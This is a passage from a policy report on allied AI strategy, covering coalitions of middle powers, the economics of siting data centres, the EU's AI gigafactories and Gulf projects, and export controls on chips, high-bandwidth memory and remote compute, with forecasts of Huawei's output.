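In a dispute with the United States, the coalition could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them. But Washington could respond by withholding chip designs or design software, or by using its export controls to block sales of some of the coalition's equipment. Several members also depend on American troops. South Korea could cause great damage by halting memory exports, but Washington might well doubt that it would, because doing so would risk the alliance that helps defend it against North Korea.

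A coalition of middle powers would have similar leverage over chips against China, but much less military protection than it has with American help. The United States could also divide the coalition by offering one member a better deal. The coalition is therefore more useful as insurance than as a third bloc. Its members could buy AI services and test models together, and they could share computing capacity if one lost access to an American supplier.

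### Competing in deployment

Middle powers could spend most of their effort on using AI well and leave building frontier models to others. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives historical support for this approach in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), where he argues that countries gained most from past industrial revolutions by spreading general-purpose technologies throughout their economies. The United States overtook Britain partly by training many ordinary engineers who could apply new machinery across industries, even though it did not lead in every new invention.

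Wide use of AI can be worth more than a better model, so it can justify more spending. If a country pays $1 trillion a year in wages, and 20% of its workers use AI that saves them 5% of their time, the time saved is worth $10 billion a year. A better model that raised the saving to 6% would add $2 billion a year, while doubling the number of users with the same model would add $10 billion. Doubling use would require training and new software, but the country could spend up to $8 billion a year more on these than on the better model and still gain more overall.

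The calculation assumes that new users benefit as much as the first ones, who may have had the most to gain. It also leaves out cyber defence, where the quality of the model matters more.

The main objection is that a country that deploys AI without building its own models becomes more dependent on foreign suppliers. If its hospitals, banks and ministries all rely on one American model, losing access does far more damage than it would have before they adopted it. A country can limit this danger by requiring important systems to work with more than one supplier's model and by keeping an open-weight model ready on its own hardware.

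However, many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and some repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants said several companies were already turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable, or were mixing the two. A joint model built by middle powers could give them another fallback. It would only need to be good enough to keep essential services running. Deployment should therefore come first, with a modest model-building effort to support it.

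### Small groups built on complementary strengths

Some tasks need only a few countries. The United States coordinated with the Netherlands and Japan when it restricted chip-making equipment in October 2022, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. The United States, Japan and the EU account for about 91% of the world's chip-making equipment, so adding 20 more countries could not have increased the group's control by much.

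Larger groups also have more places where something can go wrong. Suppose each member has a 5% chance each year of leaking a secret or failing to enforce a rule. If these failures are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95^n

Here n is the number of members. The chance is about 14% with three members, 40% with ten and 72% with 25. The 5% is illustrative, and real members would differ greatly. But the calculation shows why a group that must keep secrets should add a country only if it contributes something the others lack.

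Other tasks benefit from a larger coalition. A common market for AI services becomes more valuable as more countries join, and so does a chip-tracking system, because smugglers look for countries outside it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some observers saw Pax Silica as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the semiconductor supply chain. A large group with loose rules is badly suited to enforcing chokepoints, because enforcement depends on the few members that control each stage of the chain.

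Carney called this approach "variable geometry", meaning different coalitions for different issues. It lets the United States join the groups where it is needed without leading all of them. For example, Britain and the United States already test some Chinese models together, and Japan and Australia could invest in mineral refining without waiting for the United States.

A small group is vulnerable because one member may be impossible to replace. If the Netherlands stopped cooperating on EUV machines, no combination of other countries could fill the gap. That gives the Dutch government a strong bargaining position and makes it the obvious target of Chinese pressure. The other members would have to share the cost of Dutch cooperation. If restrictions cost Dutch companies $1 billion a year in sales but were worth $3 billion to the rest of the group, the others could compensate the Netherlands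 in full and still be better off.

The most promising design combines these approaches. Pax Silica can remain a broad forum for trade and investment, open to non-democracies that supply minerals or money. Small groups can make the binding commitments, with members chosen based on what they control and how much the others trust them. Middle powers can keep their own arrangements in case the United States becomes unreliable.

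A useful commitment would state what each member must supply or withhold, who bears the cost, and how much warning a member must give before cutting another off. For instance, the Netherlands might accept limits on ASML's sales in return for guaranteed access to American models. The Pax Silica Declaration does not require either side to make such a promise.

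## Building data centres in allied countries

A coalition gains compute outside the United States only if companies build data centres there. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) found that a site's value depends more on how soon it gets electricity than on cheap power or tax breaks.

### A model data centre in ten countries

The three researchers, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, modelled the finances of the same data centre in the United States and Canada, four European countries (Britain, Finland, France and Germany), India, South Korea, Australia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The site draws 100 megawatts, about a tenth as much as the largest AI data centre in early 2026. The model compares what the owner spends on chips, construction, cooling, electricity, staff and tax with what it earns over 12 years, and adds an estimate of what the business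 is worth after that.

The main assumptions are:

- An hour of computing on Nvidia's GB200 chips sells for $10 at first, and less as newer chips appear.
- The chips are busy 70% of the time, and the owner replaces them every four years.
- Customers pay the same price in every country.
- The owner is a hyperscaler that pays from its own profits, and it discounts future income by about 6% a year.
- Each result is the average of two cases, one in which the site waits for a grid connection and one in which it starts on its own gas generators.

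On these assumptions, an American site is worth about $10 billion over its life. The table shows how much of that the owner would lose from various setbacks.

| Setback | Loss | Share of the site's value |
|---|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million | 8.8% |
| One-year delay | $543 million | 5.4% |
| Doubled electricity price | $441 million | 4.4% |
| Six-month delay | $353 million | 3.5% |
| Loss of state tax incentives | $338 million | 3.4% |
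| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million | 1.7% |

Most of the cost of delay comes from discounting. At a 6% discount rate, $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth $9.43 billion, a loss of about $570 million, which is close to the model's $543 million. A company that discounts at 10% would lose about $910 million. A developer racing to train a better AI model could lose even more, because its rivals would use the year to attract customers and improve their own models.

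The price of electricity matters less than how soon a site can open, because electricity costs little compared with what the chips earn. A site drawing 100 MW all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, which costs about $66 million at the model's American price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. At full capacity, the site initially earns nearly $200 million a month. A company could therefore pay about 2.2 times the American electricity price and still be better off if that let it open a year sooner. Cheap land and labour matter even less, since chips and other computing equipment make up 70% to 80% of the upfront cost and sell for similar prices everywhere.

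### How the ranking changes with speed

The UAE ranks first, with a site worth about 3.5% more than an American one. The United States is second, followed by Finland and Canada, then India. Germany, where projects take longest, is last. Each row in the next table changes only one country's timeline.

| Change | Country's rank |
|---|---|
| United States speeds up by nine months | From second to first |
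| United States slows down by a year | From second to fifth |
| India speeds up by a year | From fifth to second |
| UAE slows down by 18 months | From first to fourth |

Data centre construction in the United States could plausibly slow. Legislators in several states, including Virginia and Georgia, have proposed blocking new data centres. Days after the November 2026 midterm elections, OpenAI promised to change how it builds its sites, as Combs (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*. If local opposition added a year to American projects, companies would have a financial reason to consider building in Finland and Canada.

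The ranking is less reliable than the finding about delay because it assumes that revenue is the same everywhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that 5% more revenue would raise a site's value by about 8.5%, so about 2% more at a US site would offset the UAE's advantage over the United States. They found that the prices Google and Amazon charged for older chips were within 10% of one another across most countries, but 23% higher in South Korea. If a new South Korean site could charge that much more, its value would rise by nearly 40%, while the extra 16 months it takes to build there would lower it by only about 7%.

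The timelines also involve a good deal of judgement. The American estimate draws on 20 large projects, while the estimate for India's grid relies mainly on two, in Mumbai and Chennai. The UAE estimate depends largely on one campus and predates the war with Iran.

### Waiting for the grid

A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and few grids have that much to spare. Developers may wait years for permission to connect, then longer for new power lines and transformers, which change the voltage. In North America, large transformers now take more than two years on average to arrive, up from one year before the COVID-19 pandemic.

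Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the times from approval to first operation in this table. They took the grid queue figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and local reports.

| Place | Approval to first operation | Wait for a grid connection |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 22 months | No figure |
| United States | 24 months | 1 to 3 years; up to 7 in northern Virginia |
| United Kingdom | 34 months | 5 to 7 years |
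| South Korea | 40 months | No figure |
| Germany | 42 months | Up to 7 years |
| Netherlands | Not in the model | Up to 10 years |
| Japan (Kanto region) | Not in the model | More than 5 years |
| Spain | Not in the model | 3 to 5 years |
| Italy | Not in the model | Under 3 years |

The queues are longer than the building times partly because the building times include sites that start running on their own generators. Those times also leave out early planning, and a site needs roughly another year after opening to reach full capacity.

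Governments could shorten many of these waits without building anything. Developers often file several requests for one project, and people in the industry say two-thirds of data-centre requests disappear when applicants have to pay. Charging for requests could therefore shrink a queue of 30 gigawatts (GW) to about 10 GW. Grid operators could also connect more sites if those sites agreed to use less power at peak times. The IEA estimates that cutting their demand 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, would make room for 110 GW of new data centres in the United States and the EU.

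Some governments already move quickly. Texas approved gas turbines for OpenAI's data centre in Abilene in 11 days. France has prepared four sites near power stations where it promises an almost immediate grid connection, and Britain hopes its "AI Growth Zones" will cut the wait for a connection by up to five years. Faster reviews can miss environmental damage, so a government has to decide which checks it can safely shorten.

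### Gas generators as a temporary fix

A developer can avoid much of the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American site takes 18 months to open this way, compared with 30 months if it relies on the grid. They value the year saved at about $543 million. Even if turbine prices doubled, the owner would pay only an extra $168 million.

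The turbines are now scarce. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, has sold all it can produce through 2028, and large turbines from other companies can take two to three years or more to arrive. An ally that orders now will therefore save less time than the American companies that ordered early.

Power from a site's own turbines also usually costs more than power from the grid, because the owner needs spare generators and often batteries in case a turbine fails. A gas plant that Google is building for a Texas data centre could emit more carbon dioxide each year than the city of San Francisco. Turbines work well for sites of a few hundred megawatts, but they are hard to scale up to several gigawatts. Most operators therefore plan to switch to the grid once they can.

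Cleaner options have drawbacks too. Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, can arrive within three or four months but are more expensive. Solar panels with batteries need a lot of land, though they could compete with gas on cost in sunny places such as Australia and Spain.

### China's electricity supply

China generates far more electricity than any other country. In 2000 it generated a third as much as the United States, and by 2024 it generated nearly two and a half times as much. Epoch AI expects the world's AI data centres to need more than 100 GW by 2030. Running 100 GW all year takes 876 terawatt-hours (TWh). The table compares this with what each place generated in 2023.

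| Place | Electricity generated in 2023 | 876 TWh as a share of that |
|---|---|---|
| China | 9,500 TWh | 9% |
| United States | 4,300 TWh | 20% |
| India | 1,900 TWh | 46% |
| Gulf monarchies | 800 TWh | 110% |

China cannot make full use of this advantage without more chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put its AI chip production in 2025 at only 1% to 4% of the American level, and say it has enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make. The United States has the opposite problem. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said his company is short of power rather than chips. If China obtained many more chips, it could probably start using them faster than the United States could.

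The United States, its major allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone, which puts them well ahead of China. Without India, which does not pass the democracy test used here, they would be roughly level with China, at about 11,000 TWh. But a power station in Canada or Finland cannot supply a data centre in Virginia, so using the allies' combined electricity for AI requires building data centres in several countries.

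### The EU's gigafactories

The EU's main plan for building data centres is to help private companies build up to seven "AI gigafactories", at a total cost of about €30 billion. The European Commission announced the funding initiative in February 2025, and its informal call for interest drew 77 proposals covering 60 sites. The formal call for bids opened on July 30, 2026. EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, had earlier planned it for "February 2026 or later".

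The programme has since slipped further. Bids were originally due on November 12, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. A November 5 notice in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline to December 3 for the three larger sites and to February 4, 2027, for up to four smaller ones. The February date gives governments more time to approve their share of the money. Haeck's *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing plans for the largest sites.

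The Commission wants the sites running by mid-2028, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies*. That is about 17 months after the last bids arrive, and the EU still has to choose the winners in that time. In the Carnegie model, most countries take two to three years to get from approval to first operation, so the date is realistic only for sites that already have permits and power.

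Even if finished on time, the gigafactories would be modest by American standards. Early plans called for about 100,000 AI chips per site, roughly what OpenAI's Abilene data centre was running in December 2025. The current rules require each site to have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful public AI centres. The larger sites can start with about twice as many and expand later, according to w.media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*. The programme's total cost is about 5% of what the biggest American technology companies expected to spend on computing in 2026.

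Private investors have to provide most of the money for the EU's AI gigafactories. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU will promise to buy computing time rather than pay for construction. Its purchases will be worth up to 17% of the cost of each site's computing equipment, and participating states must at least match that. The EU has committed €1 billion so far, and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget.

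Guaranteed purchases are a sensible subsidy, since revenue affects a site's value more than construction costs do. But they do not connect a site to the grid any sooner. They may also do little for European independence, because the rules let American hyperscalers be major customers, and those companies' services may be exempt from the sites' sovereignty conditions. The chips will also still be American, as Stan (2026) noted in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*.

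### What a host country gains

An ally can benefit from a data centre it does not own. The host government can tax the operator, inspect the building, require some data to stay in the country and insist on local partners. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a site also has more reason to negotiate with it than one that serves the country from abroad.

Some governments give much of this value away to attract investors. India has announced a 20-year tax holiday for foreign data-centre operators, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate could save the owner of a 100 MW site more than $500 million. Opening a year sooner would be worth about as much to the owner, and the government would still collect the tax. The government could ask the company to pay for new power lines, or to cut its demand when the grid is short of power, in return for faster approval.

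Hosting a data centre gives a government much less control over the AI itself. The owner decides which models run on the chips, and a model left on site would soon become outdated without updates from its developer.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare countries that host a lot of compute to the oil exporters in OPEC and argue that shutting down even a few per cent of the world's compute could do real damage. The threat would be strongest when compute was scarce and companies could not move their work elsewhere. But the host would lose tax revenue, its own hospitals and businesses might depend on the same site, and other companies would hesitate to build there. A host is therefore better placed to bargain over taxes and safety rules than to force a foreign government to change its policy.

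### The case for building in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies offer money, land and governments that can tell state-owned utilities to put data centres first. The UAE's largest project, a campus in Abu Dhabi, is meant to reach 5 GW. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) supports building in the Gulf to extend American influence and keep these countries from turning to China. The American deal with the UAE would allow it to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. At that rate, the UAE would import as many chips in less than 18 months as seven gigafactories with 100,000 each would hold. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres.

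Egan's support depends on the sites having strong security and on the most advanced training staying in the United States and its closest allies. The danger that Gulf governments will turn to China is limited for now because China has few AI chips to spare, but it could grow if China produced more.

The war between the United States and Iran, which began in February 2026, has weakened the case for building data centres in the Gulf. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Cloud companies usually keep several separate data centres in a region so that one can take over if another fails. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, this safeguard failed because the attacks knocked out two of Amazon's three UAE zones at once. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East’s data centre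 push endures under the cloud of war* that satellite images showed damage to two Amazon sites in Bahrain in July.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how war would affect the UAE's position. A short war that delayed construction by six months and moderately raised building and insurance costs would leave a UAE site worth 1.7% less than an American one. A longer war, with a one-year delay and larger cost increases, would put the UAE in sixth place, 7.8% behind the United States and about 11 percentage points below its pre-war position. Delay would explain only about half of the 11-point drop, so building quickly would not be enough to restore the UAE's lead.

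Insurance could cost far more than in these scenarios. In the longer-war scenario, the owner pays 1% of the site's upfront cost each year for insurance. One estimate after the fighting began put the price of war cover at 5% of the insured value. If that were an annual price and the owner insured the whole site, the premium would be five times as high as in the model.

In response to the threat, the UAE will probably spread the Abu Dhabi project across several sites and may put some of them underground, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is going ahead as planned. Fattah and colleagues report that the first 200 MW, or 4% of the planned total, was due in the last quarter of 2026. They also found that some international investors were pressing on while others were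 waiting.

*The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argues that the attacks did not end the Gulf's AI ambitions and that Iran was trying to make investors hesitate. Continued construction supports the first claim, because it shows that Gulf governments are still willing to pay for data centres. It is weaker evidence that the allies can rely on those data centres in a war.

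The Gulf would struggle to meet the allies' needs even in peacetime. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi project could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Gulf sites are also too far from Asia for services that need very fast responses, and some countries require companies to process certain data within their borders.

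Democratic hosts can also be attacked. North Korean missiles can reach South Korea, and Chinese missiles can reach Japan and Taiwan. Finland and Canada avoid some of these dangers. In the model, both stay ahead of an American site that opens a year late, so they are at most about 5% behind the United States. The UAE would lose more than that in a long war, before counting the risk that a non-democratic host would seize the site.

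The Gulf is therefore best suited to work that the allies could do without, such as running widely available models for nearby customers. The allies should train their most advanced models in democracies, and keep the parameters of unreleased models there too. They should also have enough spare capacity elsewhere to take over essential services if the Gulf sites went offline.

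## Restricting authoritarian states' access to chips and models

The allies' lead in compute depends on how many data centres they build and how many AI chips China can buy or make. Allied companies dominate several steps in making these chips, so their governments can use export controls to limit China's supply. The controls have held back Chinese chip production a great deal. They do much less to stop Chinese developers from copying models, and China can retaliate by withholding minerals.

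### Using chokepoints to limit chip output

An AI chip needs every one of its components, so the scarcest one limits how many chips a country can make. If a country can make enough logic for 2 million AI chips a year but enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for only 500,000, it can finish only 500,000 chips, and making more logic would not help. Other countries can therefore limit its production most by withholding the component it is shortest of.

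The allies can restrict China's access to lithography machines, advanced fabrication and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), all of which China struggles to replace. Without ASML's EUV machines, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes with older deep-ultraviolet machines, which is slower and more expensive. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Chinese designers that cannot use TSMC's factories have to accept less powerful logic chips. The leading HBM suppliers are two South Korean companies and one American company.

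The United States cannot impose these restrictions alone. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over some goods that other countries make with American technology. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, widened that claim. But American officials cannot inspect a warehouse in Taiwan or South Korea unless the local government agrees. They could threaten a foreign company that refused to cooperate, but the United States often needs the same company for its own chips.

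Huawei's chips show how much local enforcement matters. In 2024 Huawei got around the controls by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found logic from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

### Finished chips

US policy on selling finished chips to China has changed direction several times since 2025. The table draws on Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest rule, and on notices in the Federal Register (2025) and from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026).

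| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the rule | Looser |
| September 2025 | A new rule extends restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates | Tighter |
| November 2025 | The government suspends the affiliates rule until November 9, 2026 | Looser |
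| January 2026 | Officials begin to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case | Looser |
| May 2026 | Guidance confirms that Chinese-owned companies outside China still need licences | No change |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts remote use and adds licence requirements for five countries | Tighter |

As of December 2026, exporters need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, and their chances of getting one depend on how powerful the chips are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review only for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979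 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia's newer B300 exceeds the bandwidth limit, so officials start from a presumption of refusal.

The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers. An independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and the buyer must screen the chips' remote users. A company's shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States.

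That cap could still allow large sales. If a company had shipped 1 million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, so those 500,000 chips would provide more than half as much AI compute as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. The policy's effect therefore depends on how many licences officials approve.

### Manufacturing equipment and its servicing

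If China cannot buy finished chips, it has more reason to make its own, so the allies also restrict manufacturing equipment. A ban on new machines does not affect the DUV machines already in SMIC's factories. But those machines need spare parts, software updates and specialist engineers, so withholding service would gradually reduce what the factories can make.

If a factory with 100 machines got no outside service and a tenth of its working machines failed each year, about 59 would still work after five years (100 × 0.9^5). The rate is illustrative, and Chinese engineers would learn to make some repairs themselves. A ban on servicing lithography machines would need support from the Netherlands and Japan, where the manufacturers are based.

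The allies also leave some important equipment uncontrolled. Huawei plans to work around its lack of EUV machines by stacking two layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips and expects to use the technique in an AI chip in 2030. The table lists some of the equipment this requires, based on Epoch AI's review.

| Step | Main suppliers | Covered by export controls? |
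|---|---|---|
| Etching vertical channels through the silicon | Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Lam Research only |
| Filling the channels with metal | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Yes |
| Bonding two whole wafers | EV Group (Austria) | No |
| Bonding individual pieces of silicon | Besi (Netherlands), Applied Materials (US) | No |
| Checking the bonds | KLA and Onto Innovation (US), Camtek (Israel) | No |

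Export controls can hurt the country that imposes them if its allies don't impose them too. If a Chinese factory can buy an etching machine from Japan's Tokyo Electron, US restrictions on Lam Research cost an American company a sale without denying China the machine.

Stacking will be much harder for AI chips than for phone chips because large pieces of silicon are more likely to contain a defect. A simple formula gives the share that work:

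yield = e^(−D × A)

The share of chips that work depends on the number of defects per square millimetre and the chip's area. If 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, then at the same defect rate about 12% of AI chips measuring 800 square millimetres would work. When a factory stacks two untested pieces, both must work, so the share is squared, which gives 49% for phone chips and between 1% and 2% for AI chips. A factory that tested the pieces first could discard the bad ones and produce roughly eight times as many working AI chips. Machines such as Besi's, which bond tested pieces one at a time, could therefore be especially useful to Huawei.

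Chinese buyers accounted for 45% of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of chip-bonding machines, in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year, according to Epoch AI. Some of those machines may be for ordinary products, but Besi could lose a large share of its sales if the Dutch government restricted them. The American company Applied Materials also sells bonding machines that are not under export controls, so the United States would have a weak case for asking the Netherlands to act first.

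### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is the tightest limit on Huawei's chip production, and the allies restricted it late. In the last months of 2024, before US controls on HBM took effect, Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI used that stockpile to work out how many chips Huawei could still make in 2026:

- It assumed that Huawei got 80% of the stacks. At 16 gigabytes (GB) each, they held about 166 million GB.
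- It estimated that Huawei's late-2024 and 2025 chips used about 122 million GB, including losses during packaging.
- The remaining 45 million GB could supply about 280,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, after further packaging losses.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) smuggled into China during 2025 probably saved enough of the stockpile to make another 150,000 chips. The late export controls therefore did little to limit Huawei's 2025 output, but they should matter more once the stockpile runs out, which Epoch AI expects in 2026. Negotiating a joint restriction in public could give buyers time to stock up, so the allies need to agree on the terms privately and apply them on the same day.

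### Remote use

A Chinese company can avoid controls on exports to China by renting chips in another country. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent companies are headquartered, in China or another place under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), counted across data centres that share work as one system. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence.

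The threshold equals about 760 H100s. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, all 760 would take about two months to match the 4 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-R1. The rule could therefore stop a Chinese developer from renting enough chips to train a much larger model, but still let it train one the size of a leading Chinese model from early 2025.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. It applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after it receives the chips, even if the operator took no part in the original sale. But a cloud company may not know who ultimately owns a customer. Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags*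 (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

Some officials may prefer to let Chinese companies rent American chips under supervision. The provider keeps the chips, so it can see some of what a customer does with them and can cut off the customer's access later. But the customer can still use the chips to train a model, and it keeps the model after the rental ends.

### Distillation and open-weight models

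Chip controls do not prevent distillation, because a developer that copies a model needs only the model's answers to a large number of questions. If the price were $10 per million tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20,000, far less than developing a frontier model.

A provider could limit each account to 1,000 answers a day to hinder distillation, but someone with 1,000 accounts could still collect a million answers in one day. Better defences include checking customers' identities, looking for groups of accounts that ask similar questions, and hiding the model's intermediate reasoning. Each places some burden on honest customers. Suppose one in 1,000 of a provider's million accounts is used to distil the model. A detector that catches 90% of these accounts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would flag about 900 distilling accounts and 10,000 honest ones. The provider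 would need to investigate further before closing accounts, which would give the distillers more time to collect answers.

One provider's defences achieve little if copiers can use a rival's similar model instead. Companies could share information about suspicious accounts, and governments could penalise firms that open accounts on someone else's behalf. Even a perfect defence would lengthen Chinese developers' lag but not make it permanent, because they also do their own research. A copied model still needs compute to run, so chip shortages would limit how widely China could use it.

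Distillation is unnecessary when a developer publishes a model's parameters, because anyone can download the model itself. The November rule removed the export classification that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for AI model parameters. The US government can still restrict particular models by order, as it briefly did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026, but it cannot recall an open-weight model after release. Banning future open-weight releases would deprive allies of American models that they could run on their own hardware, and might push them towards Chinese ones.

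### Forecasting Huawei's output

The best evidence that controls work comes from comparing Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimated how many chips each would produce in 2026 and how powerful they would be.

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| Average power, in H100-equivalents | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
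| Total compute, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

Huawei's output is just under 4% of Nvidia's, and the top of Epoch AI's range is 6%. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's chip count by working out how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Huawei chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
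| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

The total matches Huawei's expectation, as reported by The Wall Street Journal, but the mix is less certain. About a third of the chips use foreign HBM, which China may struggle to replace.

Epoch AI estimated what Huawei could make in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. It started with forecasts of how much factory capacity the Chinese memory makers CXMT and XMC would devote to HBM, then allowed for defects, other Chinese buyers and the five months needed to turn a wafer into a finished chip. In this scenario, Nvidia has 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it produces about 100 times as much compute in total. The same calculation for 2026 gives a gap of nearly 200 times, mostly because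 Chinese HBM is so scarce.

The 1% figure leaves out smuggled HBM and slower kinds of memory, so it is not a forecast of Huawei's total output. In 2026, the 990,000 chips that use Chinese memory of either kind would provide about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Huawei might exceed 1% in 2028 if it kept using slower memory, but its published plans do not include this. The measure also somewhat favours Nvidia. Huawei's share in the 2028 scenario is 3.2% when measured by memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can run a model.

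The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had earlier reached similar results, putting Huawei's output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time, but Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei had made exactly that many. Huawei therefore expanded faster than outsiders expected but still did not catch up, because Nvidia was also growing.

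Export controls explain only part of the gap. Nvidia also has better software, built up over years of work with leading AI developers. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia's. But the controls directly caused the shortage of HBM and SMIC's lack of EUV machines, both of which reduce Huawei's output.

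### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Critics argue that controls give Chinese companies a protected market and a reason to replace foreign suppliers. Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, argues that keeping China dependent on American chips would be better. Nvidia would also gain sales from this approach. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a September report that reached a similar conclusion about the effect on Chinese suppliers.

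Sales figures give this argument some support. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* say Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years. Wider use of Huawei's chips also helps the company find and fix problems in its software. But Beijing is pushing for domestic suppliers to meet up to 80% of demand, so relaxing the controls would not necessarily restore Nvidia's position.

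Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) helps test the critics' argument. It projects the ratio of US compute in 2030 to the compute Chinese firms can use, including chips they rent abroad, under two scenarios. In the first, Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips through American hyperscalers. In the second, Washington enforces controls on remote use and smuggling and withdraws licences for the H200.

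| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised access | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead in both columns. The critics can be right about the size of the lead only if the controls themselves cause the faster growth. Even if the controls were its only cause, the American lead would be fivefold under either policy. In the meantime, the lead would be larger under strict controls, at 12 times in 2027 compared with 7 times under supervised access.

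The critics' argument is stronger for the years after 2030. A Chinese chip industry that made its own machines and memory would no longer be vulnerable to allied controls, and could compete for customers abroad. The case for strict controls therefore depends on whether the next few years matter more than later ones. They would if AI began to speed up its own development, since even a temporary lead could then have lasting effects.

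Allied companies would bear much of the cost through lost sales, which could reduce their spending on research. Rhodium Group suggests that the allies create a market for key technologies outside China that is large enough to keep their companies competitive. Without a replacement for Chinese demand, the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments would have less reason to tighten their own export rules.

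### China's hold on minerals and older chips

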